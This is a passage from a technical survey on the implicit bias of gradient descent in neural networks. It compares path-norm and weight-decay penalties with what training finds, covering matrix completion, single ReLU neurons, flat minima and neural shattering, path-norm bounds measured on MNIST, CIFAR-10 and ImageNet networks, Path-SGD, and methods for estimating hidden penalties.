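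If α = 0, every neuron starts at the origin and the squared distance is the sum of squared weights. The penalty is then weight decay, which is equivalent to the ℓ2 path norm. If α is very large, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, as in lazy training, and the penalty becomes the squared RKHS norm of the tangent kernel. The factor 1 + α² keeps the penalty from vanishing in this limit.

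Like the path-norm problem at infinite width, this problem is convex in the distribution of the neurons. Neumayer and colleagues proved that, for suitable starting distributions, it has a unique solution for every α > 0 and that this solution changes continuously with α. Feature learning and kernel behaviour are therefore the two ends of one continuous family of norm-penalised networks.

They have not proved that gradient descent follows this family, so they compared its results with the family on ten points in the plane, using 5,004 neurons. The functions looked very similar at large starting scales but clearly different at small ones. The table compares the penalty of the network that gradient descent found with the lowest penalty of any perfect fit, which they computed numerically.

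| Starting scale α | Lowest penalty | Penalty after gradient descent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 94 | 25% |
| 1 | 126 | 153 | 21% |
| 10 | 727 | 950 | 31% |
| 24 | 338 | 574 | 70% |
| 66 | 279 | 287 | 3% |

The agreement is close only at the largest scale, where kernel theory already describes training. At the smallest scale, where the penalty is almost the path norm, gradient descent reached a penalty about 25 per cent above the minimum.

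## When gradient descent and a norm penalty choose different functions

In the cases covered so far, gradient descent from small weights ended at a minimum-norm network or fairly close to one. In other problems it ends with a far larger norm than the minimum, or stops without fitting the labels. Large training steps also bias training towards flat minima, which can have a very large path norm.

### A matrix problem in which every norm diverges

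A two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs multiplies its input by a matrix W = W₂W₁, where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers. In matrix completion, training sees only some entries of W and has to fill in the rest. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, fix three of the four entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
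|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x (unseen) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every value of x fits the data perfectly. Weight decay on the two layers is equivalent to a penalty on the nuclear norm of W (the sum of its singular values), which here equals √(x² + 4). This norm is smallest at x = 0, so weight decay selects that value in the limit as its strength goes to zero.

From half of all random starting points, gradient descent instead sends x to infinity. The determinant of W is W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁, which is −1 for every perfect fit. Under gradient flow from balanced layers, the determinant keeps its initial sign, because the singular values shrink too slowly near zero to reach zero. If the sign is positive, W₁₁W₂₂ must stay above W₁₂W₂₁. Training drives W₁₂W₂₁ towards 1 and W₂₂ towards 0, so x = W₁₁ grows without limit. Once the loss (half the sum of squared errors) has fallen to 0.0001, W₂₂ is at most 0.014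 in size and W₁₁ is at least about 70. Every matrix norm grows with W₁₁. Scaling down the starting weights does not prevent this, because it does not change the sign of the determinant.

Meanwhile the smaller singular value tends to zero, so W approaches a matrix of rank 1. Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent on such networks favours low rank over low norm. Their result does not depend on the corner entry being exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, the matrix has rank 1 at x = 100, and a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with x at 100 or above, even though the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01.

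This example shows that gradient descent does not always minimise a norm, but it concerns linear networks with several outputs. Gradient descent does not always find low-rank solutions either. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, trained a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs on two examples. The network can fit both examples perfectly with a hidden weight matrix of rank 1, in which the two neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions and each neuron responds to one example. They proved that if the angle between the inputs is between 90 and 180 degrees and the two label vectors are not parallel, gradient flow from small weights never converges to such a fit. At 135 degrees, it ends far from rank 1 with a probability of at least 28 per cent. They also proved that in sufficiently deep ReLU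 networks, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has weight matrices close to rank 1 on average, so an explicit norm penalty can itself favour low rank in deep networks.

### No exact formula for a single ReLU neuron

For a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, w·x), gradient descent stays close to the minimum norm but does not minimise any fixed function of the weights. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved this with three examples:

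- input (3, −1, 0) with label 16
- input (4, 2, 0) with label 18
- input (0, γ, γ) with label 0, where γ ≥ 0 is adjustable.

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for every s ≤ 0, and the shortest perfect fit has s = 0. Training starts at w = 0, and the first two examples initially push w₂ up. If γ is positive, the neuron then becomes active on the third example and outputs too much there, so training lowers w₃. As w₂ falls towards −1, the neuron switches off on the third example. After that, w₃ stays fixed because the first two inputs have a zero in that coordinate. Training ends at s = 0 for γ = 0, at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

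Suppose some function R(w) described the bias, so that training always ended at the perfect fit with the smallest R. All these end points fit the data for every γ, so R must have the same value at each. Rotating the inputs and rescaling the labels extends the argument to other weights. Vardi and Shamir conclude that R is constant everywhere except possibly at the origin, so minimising R does not select one perfect fit over another. The proof holds for any input dimension of three or more.

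In this example, the final weight vector is only slightly longer than w*, the shortest one that fits the data perfectly. The difference is less than 0.1 per cent at γ = 5. Vardi and Shamir also proved that, in general, if gradient flow starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit, its weight vector is at most twice as long as w*. When the neuron's output on an example is too high, w·x is at least w*·x, and when it is too low, w·x is at most w*·x, so no correction moves w further from w*. Training starts at distance ‖w*‖ from w* and therefore ends within that distance, so the length of w is at most 2‖w*‖.

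With the output weight fixed at 1, this length is the ℓ2 path norm. So for one neuron, unpenalised gradient descent keeps the path norm within a constant factor of the minimum, which is enough for the path-norm bounds. The argument depends on the output being a non-decreasing function of w·x, so it does not apply to a sum of neurons with different signs.

The impossibility result comes from the flat part of the ReLU. If the activation is strictly increasing, as the leaky ReLU is, each label fixes the value of w·x, and gradient flow converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point. Vardi and Shamir show that when the output weight of a ReLU neuron is also trained, the only implicit bias a function of the weights can express is the balance between the two layers. Their proof relies on an assumption about where training converges, which they support with simulations. Neither result rules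 out a description that depends on the data as well as the weights or, as Timor and colleagues point out, a rule that holds for most data sets and starting points.

### Random inputs in high dimension

Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so they lie between the three specially chosen examples above and orthogonal inputs, for which gradient flow can find the exact minimum norm. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed networks of one or two neurons on nearly orthogonal random inputs, with output weights fixed at 1 or −1. For inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1 and labels of similar size, their analysis requires the dimension d to exceed a large constant times n², where n is the number of examples.

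A single neuron with output weight 1 can fit the positive labels, and the best it can do for the negative ones is to output zero. The minimum-norm solution pushes w·x no further below zero on those examples than it has to. Gradient descent overshoots. It starts with the neuron slightly active on every example, and its first step pushes w·x well below zero wherever the label is negative. The neuron is then inactive on these examples, so training never corrects the excess. For labels of size about 1, Lai and colleagues prove that the final weights differ from the minimum-norm weights by a distance of order

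√(n₋/d),

where n₋ is the number of negative labels. They give matching upper and lower bounds. If every label is positive, the two solutions coincide.

The solutions they call very close are close only in absolute terms. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, the minimum-norm solution has length about √(n₊/d), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. With as many positive as negative labels, the gap between the solutions is therefore of the same order as the minimum-norm solution. The norm of gradient descent's solution still stays within a constant factor of the minimum, as in Vardi and Shamir's theorem. The difference also matters little for prediction in this setting. On a new random input, both solutions typically output numbers of order √(n/d), which is below 1/√n here, so neither predicts much better than a function that always outputs zero.

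The initial weights matter more. As with orthogonal inputs, a neuron that starts inactive on a positively labelled example can stay inactive, in which case training ends at a local minimum. Lai and colleagues avoid this by choosing initial weights that activate every neuron on every example. With two neurons of opposite sign, each neuron fits the examples whose labels share its sign, and the result is never exactly the minimum-norm solution.

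### Training that never fits the noise

When the labels are noisy, a network can benefit from failing to fit them. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider labels of the form

y = β*·x + noise.

With enough data, gradient flow from small weights provably settles near the ordinary least squares solution, the linear function with the smallest squared training error. This holds at any width, even when the network is wide enough to fit every label exactly.

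The number of examples n must exceed a constant times d³ ln d. Inputs x and −x must be equally likely, the input covariance must be close to the identity, and every input must keep a minimum distance from the plane β*·x = 0. The starting weights must be at most of order 1/d overall, and each output weight must be at least twice the length of its hidden vector.

The proof begins with early alignment, in which each neuron turns according to the average of y_i x_i over the training set, with examples that don't activate it counted as zero. For noiseless linear labels, replacing x by −x leaves yx unchanged, and exactly one of the two inputs activates the neuron. The expected average is therefore half the average over all inputs, or about β*/2, whichever way the neuron points. The noise averages out, and the average deviates from its expected value by at most order √(d ln n/n) for all directions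 at once. With enough data, the neurons with positive output weights therefore all turn towards β* and the others towards −β*.

From then on, the positive neurons are active on exactly the examples with β*·x > 0, and together they act as a single neuron. They grow until they reach the least-squares fit on that half of the data. The negative neurons do the same on the other half, so the final function is

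max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x),

where β₊ and β₋ are the two least-squares solutions. Both are close to β* when n is large, which makes the function almost linear. Training stops there because neither group can improve the linear fit on its own half. Fitting the noise would require neurons that bend elsewhere, and none remain.

Boursier and Flammarion observed the same transition under less restrictive conditions when they trained a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with d = 5, using stochastic gradient descent. Up to about 3,000 examples, the network fitted every noisy label and had a much higher test loss than least squares. Beyond that, it stopped fitting them, and its test loss fell to slightly above that of least squares. The share of hidden vectors whose cosine with the least-squares direction was above 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31 per cent with 500 examples to 91 per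 cent with 5,000. A few neurons never aligned and fitted individual points, which lowered the training loss slightly. Runs with GELU activations, with the Adam optimiser and with a more complex target behaved similarly.

In this regime, the squared error beyond the noise falls as d/n because training does not reach a global minimum. A theory that assumes a perfect fit therefore cannot describe this decrease.

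### Could a penalty choose the same function?

The minimum-norm interpolator cannot, because it reproduces the noise in every label. A penalty of suitable strength can. The clearest case is Parhi and Nowak's network, with its unpenalised linear term. At infinite width the penalised problem is convex, so a solution is optimal if no new neuron would lower the training risk by more than it adds to the penalty. Let e_i be the errors of the least-squares fit. That fit alone is then the optimum whenever the penalty strength λ is at least

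max over u of |(1/n) Σ_i e_i max(0, u·x_i)|,

where u has length 1. When the target is linear, the errors are mostly noise. For noise of standard deviation σ and inputs with identity covariance, this maximum is of order σ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. A penalty just above that level returns exactly ordinary least squares.

Without the free linear term, the network needs two opposite neurons to represent β·x, and their ℓ2 path norm is 2‖β‖. The penalty then also shrinks β, by about 2λ in length if the covariance is the identity. If λ is of order σ√(d/n), this shrinkage adds a squared error of order σ²d/n, the same order as the error of least squares.

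A penalty and gradient descent can choose nearly the same function here, but under different conditions. The penalty must match the noise level. Gradient descent doesn't need this tuning, but it does need small starting weights and a sample above the threshold. With 5 inputs and 500 examples, the unpenalised network fitted the noise, while a moderate λ would still satisfy the penalty's condition, about 0.1 if σ = 1 and constants are ignored.

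The path-norm theorems also cover noisy labels for nonlinear targets in Barron space, whereas Boursier and Flammarion's theorem covers only linear targets. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar early alignment whenever a small network generates the labels, but they do not prove it.

### Why gradient descent can only stay at flat minima

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem takes the limit of infinitely small steps, but finite steps restrict where training can end. Near a minimum, the loss along a direction is approximately ½hz², where z is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.1 and h = 25, the distance grows by half at every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the curvature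 in every direction is at most 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Such minima are called flat, or stable.

The restriction matters in practice because training tends to approach this limit. Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest curvature often stays close to 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability (cited in Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*).

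Flatness limits a weighted version of the path norm. Liang and colleagues prove that every two-layer ReLU network whose curvature is at most 2/η satisfies

Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖₂ g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where L is the training loss and R the largest input length. Larger steps thus enforce a smaller weighted norm. The weight g_k depends on the data. It includes the square of the fraction of examples on which neuron k is active, multiplied by how far those inputs lie, on average, beyond the plane where the neuron switches on. (If the inactive side gives a smaller value, g_k uses that side instead.) Neurons that are active on about half the data therefore have a substantial weight, while a neuron that is active on very few examples hardly counts.

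A single neuron shows how a flat solution can have a large path norm. Suppose one input of length 1 lies on the active side of the neuron's plane, 0.01 away from it, and all other inputs lie on the inactive side. If the neuron's hidden weight vector has length 100 and its output weight is 1, it outputs 1 on that example and contributes 100 to the path norm. Changing its weights affects only one of the n terms in the average loss, so the curvature is only 3/n, or 0.003 for 1,000 examples. Training with large steps can stay at such a solution, but a path-norm penalty would strongly discourage it.

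### Neural shattering

In high dimension, there is room for many such neurons. If the inputs are uniform in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a plane at distance t from the centre cuts off a cap, and a neuron active only on that cap has a weight of order (1 − t)^(d+2). In 10 dimensions, a cap that starts halfway to the surface contains about 4 per cent of the ball. The number of separate caps that fit around the surface grows exponentially with the dimension. By switching a large neuron on or off in each cap, Liang and colleagues construct a family of functions that satisfy the flatness constraint but are very hard to learn, because a learner needs data from each cap to tell whether its neuron is on.

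They prove that, for d > 1, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) across all functions with bounded weighted norm. The table compares this limit with the rate for networks with a small ordinary path norm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs d | Best possible exponent, bounded weighted norm | Data needed for a tenfold reduction | Exponent, bounded path norm | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
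|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 0.62 | 42 times |
| 10 | 0.18 | about 300,000 times | 0.57 | 59 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 3 × 10⁵⁰ times | 0.51 | 94 times |

The two columns of exponents refer to different classes of targets, and the class with bounded weighted norm is much larger. The comparison therefore shows that flatness alone is too weak a restriction to explain good predictions in high dimension, but not that gradient descent must find a bad flat network. Flatness still has some effect, since the gap between training and test error vanishes for all flat networks as n grows, at a rate of at least n^(−1/(2d+2)). With a single input, flatness works well away from the edges of the data, where Qiao and colleagues had earlier proved the near-optimal rate n^(−4/5).

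In experiments, gradient descent found the harmful kind of solution. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 examples of a linear target with 10 inputs and noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no penalty, each neuron ended up active on at most about 10 per cent of the data but kept large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. The squared errors they report make sense only if measured against the noiseless target. Without the penalty, the error was 1.105, close to the noise variance, which means that the network had memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the neurons stayed active on much more of the data, and the error was 0.055.

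This is evidence that a penalty can prevent shattering, but the step size changed along with the penalty, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The penalised network also performed less well than the contrast suggests. For this target, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.083 (1/12), and ordinary least squares would give about 0.02 on the training inputs. The penalty therefore suppressed the noise, but probably much of the signal too.

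Sample size can explain why these runs differ from those of Boursier and Flammarion, whose networks also had a noisy linear target but ignored the noise. Boursier and Flammarion's threshold was about 3,000 examples for 5 inputs, and if it scales as d³ ln d, it would be about 34,000 for 10 inputs. Liang and colleagues used 512 examples, and they also started from weights of standard size. Step size does not fully explain why networks ignore noise, since Boursier and Flammarion's networks still did not fit the labels when the steps were very small.

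### The geometry of the inputs

Rarely active neurons do more harm when a plane can easily separate a few inputs from the rest. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) develops this point and calls a data distribution "shatterable" if planes can divide it into many small, separate groups.

They first varied how strongly the inputs concentrate near the surface of a ball. The probability that an input lies within ε of the surface is proportional to ε^α, so a smaller α means that more inputs are close to it. For five-dimensional inputs, increasing α from 0.1 to 5 raises the guaranteed exponent for the gap between training and test error from about 0.01 to 0.14, and the exponent in the corresponding lower bound from 0.05 to 0.71. The two bounds are far apart, but both improve as the data move towards the centre, and so did the error rates in experiments.

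When all the inputs lie on the surface of the sphere, a flat solution can still fit arbitrary labels. A plane can separate any one point on a sphere from all the others, so a network can give each example its own neuron, like the one with path norm 100 above. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that for any n examples with labels between −D and D, some network of width at most n fits them in this way with curvature at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples and D = 1, this solution is stable for every step size up to about 1.99. The construction needs biases, because without them every neuron's plane passes through the centre of the sphere and the neuron is active on half of the surface. For inputs uniform on the sphere, the gap then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4).

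Low-dimensional structure has the opposite effect. Suppose the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of dimension r inside a space of dimension d. On each piece, a neuron's output depends only on the part of its hidden vector that lies along that piece, so the extra dimensions don't give it new ways to isolate examples. The guaranteed rate is n^(−1/(2r+4)) for any d, although the constant may depend on d. For data on lines (r = 1), the rate is n^(−1/6).

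To test this, the researchers trained networks with noisy labels on two kinds of input in 50 dimensions. When the inputs lay on a sphere, most neurons were active on less than 10 per cent of the data, and the error against the noiseless target was 1.02, about equal to the noise variance. When they lay on a union of 20 lines, many neurons were active on 10 to 40 per cent of the data, and the error was 0.07. In other runs, increasing the dimension of the surrounding space from 10 to 500 hardly changed how fast the error on 20 lines fell as the sample size grew. The researchers also labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 Gaussian inputs with the same function plus noise. The network soon memorised the Gaussian data but resisted memorising the noise in the MNIST labels for tens of thousands of steps.

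The architecture can change the relevant geometry too. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks whose neurons see only small patches of the input, as in a convolutional network. For these networks, the flatness constraint depends on how easily a plane can isolate individual patches. For inputs uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, where flatness places no useful limit on a fully connected network, they proved a rate of nearly n^(−1/6) when the patches are small. But if planes can isolate the patches from one another, a flat network of this type can also fit any labels. In CIFAR-10 photographs, they found that patches of the usual convolutional size cluster together and are hard to isolate.

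## What measurements on trained networks show

If ordinary networks predict well because their path norm is small, unpenalised training should end with a small norm. A penalty that makes the norm much smaller should also change the test accuracy. Researchers have tested both predictions on real images.

### The 2018 experiment

E and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on two tasks: separating the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, and telling aeroplanes from cars, the first two CIFAR-10 classes. They drew the starting weights from normal distributions with the standard variances, 2/m for the output weights and 2/d for the hidden weights. They then ran Adam for 10,000 steps, either without a penalty or with an ℓ1 path-norm penalty of strength λ_n/10, a tenth of what their theorem requires. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column, which they do not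 report, is the ratio in the previous column multiplied by the constant from their theorem.

| Data | Examples n | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm / √n | Path-norm term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 | 970 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | no | 100% | 70.5% | 507 | 8,500 |
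| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 | 7.2 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 | 890 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | 100 | no | 100% | 78.7% | 162 | 2,500 |
| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 | 6.3 |

The penalty made the path norm 200 to 1,200 times smaller but changed test accuracy by less than four percentage points, raising it on CIFAR-10 and lowering it on MNIST. Unpenalised training therefore did not keep the path norm small, and the large norm did little harm to accuracy. A small path norm cannot explain why the unpenalised networks predict well at this width and with these starting weights.

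The penalty had a larger effect on the gap between training and test accuracy. On the full CIFAR-10 task, the gap shrank from 15.5 points to 0.5, but mainly because the penalised network no longer fitted the training set perfectly. With 100 MNIST images, both networks fitted every label, and the network with the smaller norm had the larger gap, 25.1 points against 21.3.

E and colleagues present the ratio of path norm to √n as an upper bound on the generalisation gap, up to logarithmic factors. They omit a factor of 4√(2 ln(2d)), where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 16.7 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 15.3 for MNIST (d = 784). Including it raises the CIFAR-10 ratio from 0.14 to 2.3. The loss in their theorem never exceeds 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing even for the penalised networks. With the same path norm, CIFAR-10 would need about 22 times as many examples to bring the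 corrected ratio down to 0.5. The penalty still brought the bound much closer to being useful, since the best earlier bounds they cite for real two-layer networks were of order 100,000.

The reported norms are also hard to reconcile with the stated penalty. At a strength of λ_n/10, the penalty is a tenth of the last column, or 0.41 for the full MNIST task. A network with all-zero weights has no penalty and, with half the squared error as the loss, a training risk of about 0.25, so the trained network was far from minimising that objective. Either Adam stopped well above the minimum, or the loss or penalty in the experiments differed from the one in the theorem. Either way, the runs show what a path-norm penalty can do in practice, but they do not test the network that the theorem describes.

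E and colleagues also found that the path norm grew with width in unpenalised networks but stayed almost constant in penalised ones. When they changed the variance of the starting weights in networks trained on 100 examples, test accuracy was much more stable with the penalty than without it. For large starting weights, the penalised network always did significantly better. This fits the kernel theory, in which large starting weights keep an unpenalised network close to its initial features.

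### How much of the norm comes from the starting weights

Much of the unpenalised networks' norm was probably there before training. Starting weights of the stated size have an ℓ1 path norm of about 1.27√(md), which is 7,100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 3,600 for the MNIST ones. After unpenalised training, the norm was 5,800 on the full CIFAR-10 task, 5,100 on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 1,600 on 100 MNIST images. It ended above the starting value only on the full MNIST task, where it reached 14,200. The formula also helps to explain why the norm grew with width.

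Random starting weights contain no information about the labels, so a bound that counts their full size is wasteful. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, count only how far each hidden vector has moved:

Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k − w_k(0)‖₂,

where w_k(0) is the starting value of w_k. The usual proof does not work for this quantity, because one cannot move the length of a difference out of the ReLU. Lei and Xie instead sort the neurons by how far they have moved, into groups whose maximum distance doubles from one group to the next, and bound the groups together. This adds only a logarithmic dependence on width. A second term in their bound covers the output weights, which can fit noise by recombining the random starting features.

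The bound was tested on two tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 with 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Network widths ran from 64 neurons to 262,144 on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The loss lay between 0 and 1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1. With all constants included, the new bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds computed did. The values are plotted as curves, with no figures given beyond "below 1".

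The standard path norm fails this test before training begins. Lei and Xie used Kaiming initialisation, which usually gives each layer's weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. If they used that variance, the ℓ2 path norm starts at about 1.6√m. At the largest width used for MNIST, the norm is about 820 and the bound is about 29.

Their networks trained only briefly. Each run ended when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256 images, that is at most about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10, at an initial step size of 0.001. The bounds therefore apply to networks that stopped near their starting point, possibly with up to a tenth of the training labels still wrong. The experiment does not show whether the bound stays below 1 if training continues until the networks fit every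 label.

The bound may also depend on width. Under Kaiming initialisation with the usual variances, the term for the starting features is about √(2m/(nd)), which is 0.2 at the largest MNIST width and doubles whenever the width quadruples. Lei and Xie write that this term does not grow with width.

Their result shows that one norm does stay small in training without a penalty, but it measures how far the weights move from their starting values rather than how large they are. Kernel theory already predicts that the weights of very wide networks move little, so the result supports the account based on starting weights more than the claim that training finds functions with a small Barron norm.

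### Deep image classifiers

In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023), Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues extended the path norm to deep networks with skip connections, biases and pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, for example by taking their maximum. This let them calculate a path-norm bound for standard image classifiers.

Their bound grows much more slowly with depth than the path-norm bounds that double with every layer. Using a method from Golowich and colleagues, they bound the average of e^(λS) instead of the average of S, where S is the best correlation with random signs and λ is a number they can choose. Each layer contributes a constant factor outside the exponential, so taking the logarithm turns the product over L layers into a sum. The best choice of λ then leaves a factor of order √L. For a residual network with 152 layers, depth contributes a factor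 of about 24, or 13 with a refined argument, compared with 2¹⁵², about 6 × 10⁴⁵, if the bound doubled at each layer. Barron and Klusowski had proved a bound of this kind for plain fully connected networks in 2019.

Gonon and colleagues applied the bound to residual networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the 18-layer network, the bound is informative only if the ℓ1 path norm is at most about 10.

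| Layers | ℓ1 path norm | Square root of the summed squares over paths |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| 34 | too large for 32-bit arithmetic | 110 |
| 50 | too large for 32-bit arithmetic | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| 101 | too large for 32-bit arithmetic | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| 152 | too large for 32-bit arithmetic | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The norm of the smallest network is about 10²⁹ times too large, so ordinary training can produce a deep network that predicts well without a small ℓ1 path norm. This is not a clean test of unpenalised training, because standard recipes for such networks usually include some weight decay.

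A network can predict well with a much smaller path norm. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights from the 18-layer network and retrained the remaining weights from an earlier point in training. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁷. Test accuracy was higher than in the full network for the first 11 rounds, and was still well above chance after 19. But a norm of 10¹⁷ is about 10¹⁶ times too large for the bound to be informative. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce an accurate network with an informative bound.

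Part of the excess arises because the bound allows for an input that activates every path at once, whereas a real input activates only some of them, and paths with opposite signs partly cancel. A maximum over nine values passes on only one of them, but the bound counts the paths through all nine. The values in the last column of the table are far smaller than the ℓ1 norm, but Gonon and colleagues have no bound that uses them.

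### Comparing many networks

A generalisation bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) looked for measures that rank networks correctly by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and comparing over 40 measures with the generalisation gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) repeated the comparison with 24 measures and a stricter criterion, which required a measure to predict the direction of change in generalisation for every controlled change of training settings, not only on average.

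According to Gonon and colleagues, the path norm correlated positively with the generalisation gap in both studies, while products of the layers' norms correlated negatively. This is evidence for the path norm over a cruder measure of weight size. However, the 2020 study found that each of the 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment. Gonon and colleagues also report that the path norm tracked the gap less well as fully connected networks became deeper. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

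A positive average correlation between the norm and the generalisation gap is weak evidence that the norm affects the gap, since a change in step size or depth can affect each separately. Changing how the training algorithm treats the norm is a more direct test.

### Path-SGD

Path-SGD, introduced in 2015, changes the geometry of training instead of adding a penalty. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that most reduces the loss for a given change in the weights. Path-SGD approximately does the same for a given change in the products of weights along paths, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a two-layer network with one output, it divides the usual step for a_k by ‖w_k‖₂² and the usual step for w_k by a_k².

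Path-SGD removes the sensitivity to how a neuron's size is split between the layers. In the earlier example of a neuron with path norm 12, the output changed at a rate between 24 and 145 per unit of error, depending on the split. Under Path-SGD with small steps, the rate is 2 for every split. Path-SGD adds about as much computation as one more example per batch, so with batches of 100 a step takes roughly 1 per cent longer.

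Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. Path-SGD often reached the same training loss faster, and they report that it also found solutions with lower test error, even when the training error was zero. Unbalanced starting weights did not affect Path-SGD. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that Path-SGD also generalised better than stochastic gradient descent in recurrent networks.

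The experiments show that the choice of algorithm affects which solution training finds, but they do not link the improvement to a small path norm. Path-SGD takes steps that are short in a measure based on squares. This measure favours spreading the output over many neurons, but the path norm does not, because splitting a neuron into equal copies leaves it unchanged. Under Path-SGD, a neuron's growth speed also does not depend on its size, so training lacks the growth pattern that selects a few neurons under ordinary gradient flow.

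### Estimating the hidden penalty

Most attempts to identify an implicit bias begin with a derivation. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate it from the trained network. Suppose the final weights θ minimise the training loss L plus λR, for some penalty R of unknown strength λ. The two gradients must then cancel:

−∇L(θ) = λ∇R(θ).

One can compute the gradients of the loss and the proposed penalty at the point where training stops, then estimate the penalty's coefficient λ by least squares. The closer the loss gradient plus λ times the penalty gradient is to zero, the better the penalty accounts for the result. For example, suppose training stops at θ = (1, 2), where the loss gradient is (−0.2, −0.4). The penalty ½‖θ‖² has gradient (1, 2), so λ = 0.2 makes the sum exactly zero. If the loss gradient were (−0.4, 0.2), no positive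 λ would bring the sum closer to zero.

Rudoler and colleagues first checked the method on deep ReLU networks trained with known penalties on absolute and squared weights, and it recovered penalties of intermediate strength accurately. They then turned to three sources of implicit regularisation:

- **Early stopping.** In linear regression, stopping early is equivalent to a penalty on squared coefficients that weakens as training continues. The estimates closely matched the theory.
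- **Finite step size.** Earlier theory predicts that steps of size η act approximately like a penalty of (η/4)‖∇L‖². The method recovered this strength from the difference between the actual steps and gradient flow.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random neurons during training. On MNIST, a penalty on squared weights explained only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not match the original test performance.

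They did not fit a path norm, which the method could distinguish from weight decay only in unbalanced networks. When the layers of a two-layer network are balanced (|a_k| = ‖w_k‖₂), weight decay and the ℓ2 path norm both have gradient a_k with respect to the output weight and w_k with respect to the hidden vector.

More importantly, the method cannot detect the bias that comes from small starting weights. At a perfect fit the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is also zero, whichever perfect fit training has found. Examining the whole course of training does not help, because gradient flow follows the loss gradient exactly at every moment, even when it ends at a minimum-norm network, as in the results on orthogonal inputs. The method measures what early stopping, dropout and finite steps add to gradient flow, so it cannot show which solution gradient flow tends to reach.

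### Could the architecture be enough?

Perhaps a network needs neither a penalty nor gradient descent to generalise. If most perfect fits to the training data predict well, almost any method that finds one will work. Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the vast majority of a large network's perfect fits "would horribly overfit", so the optimiser must favour the ones that generalise. Chiang and colleagues disputed this in 2023, arguing that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

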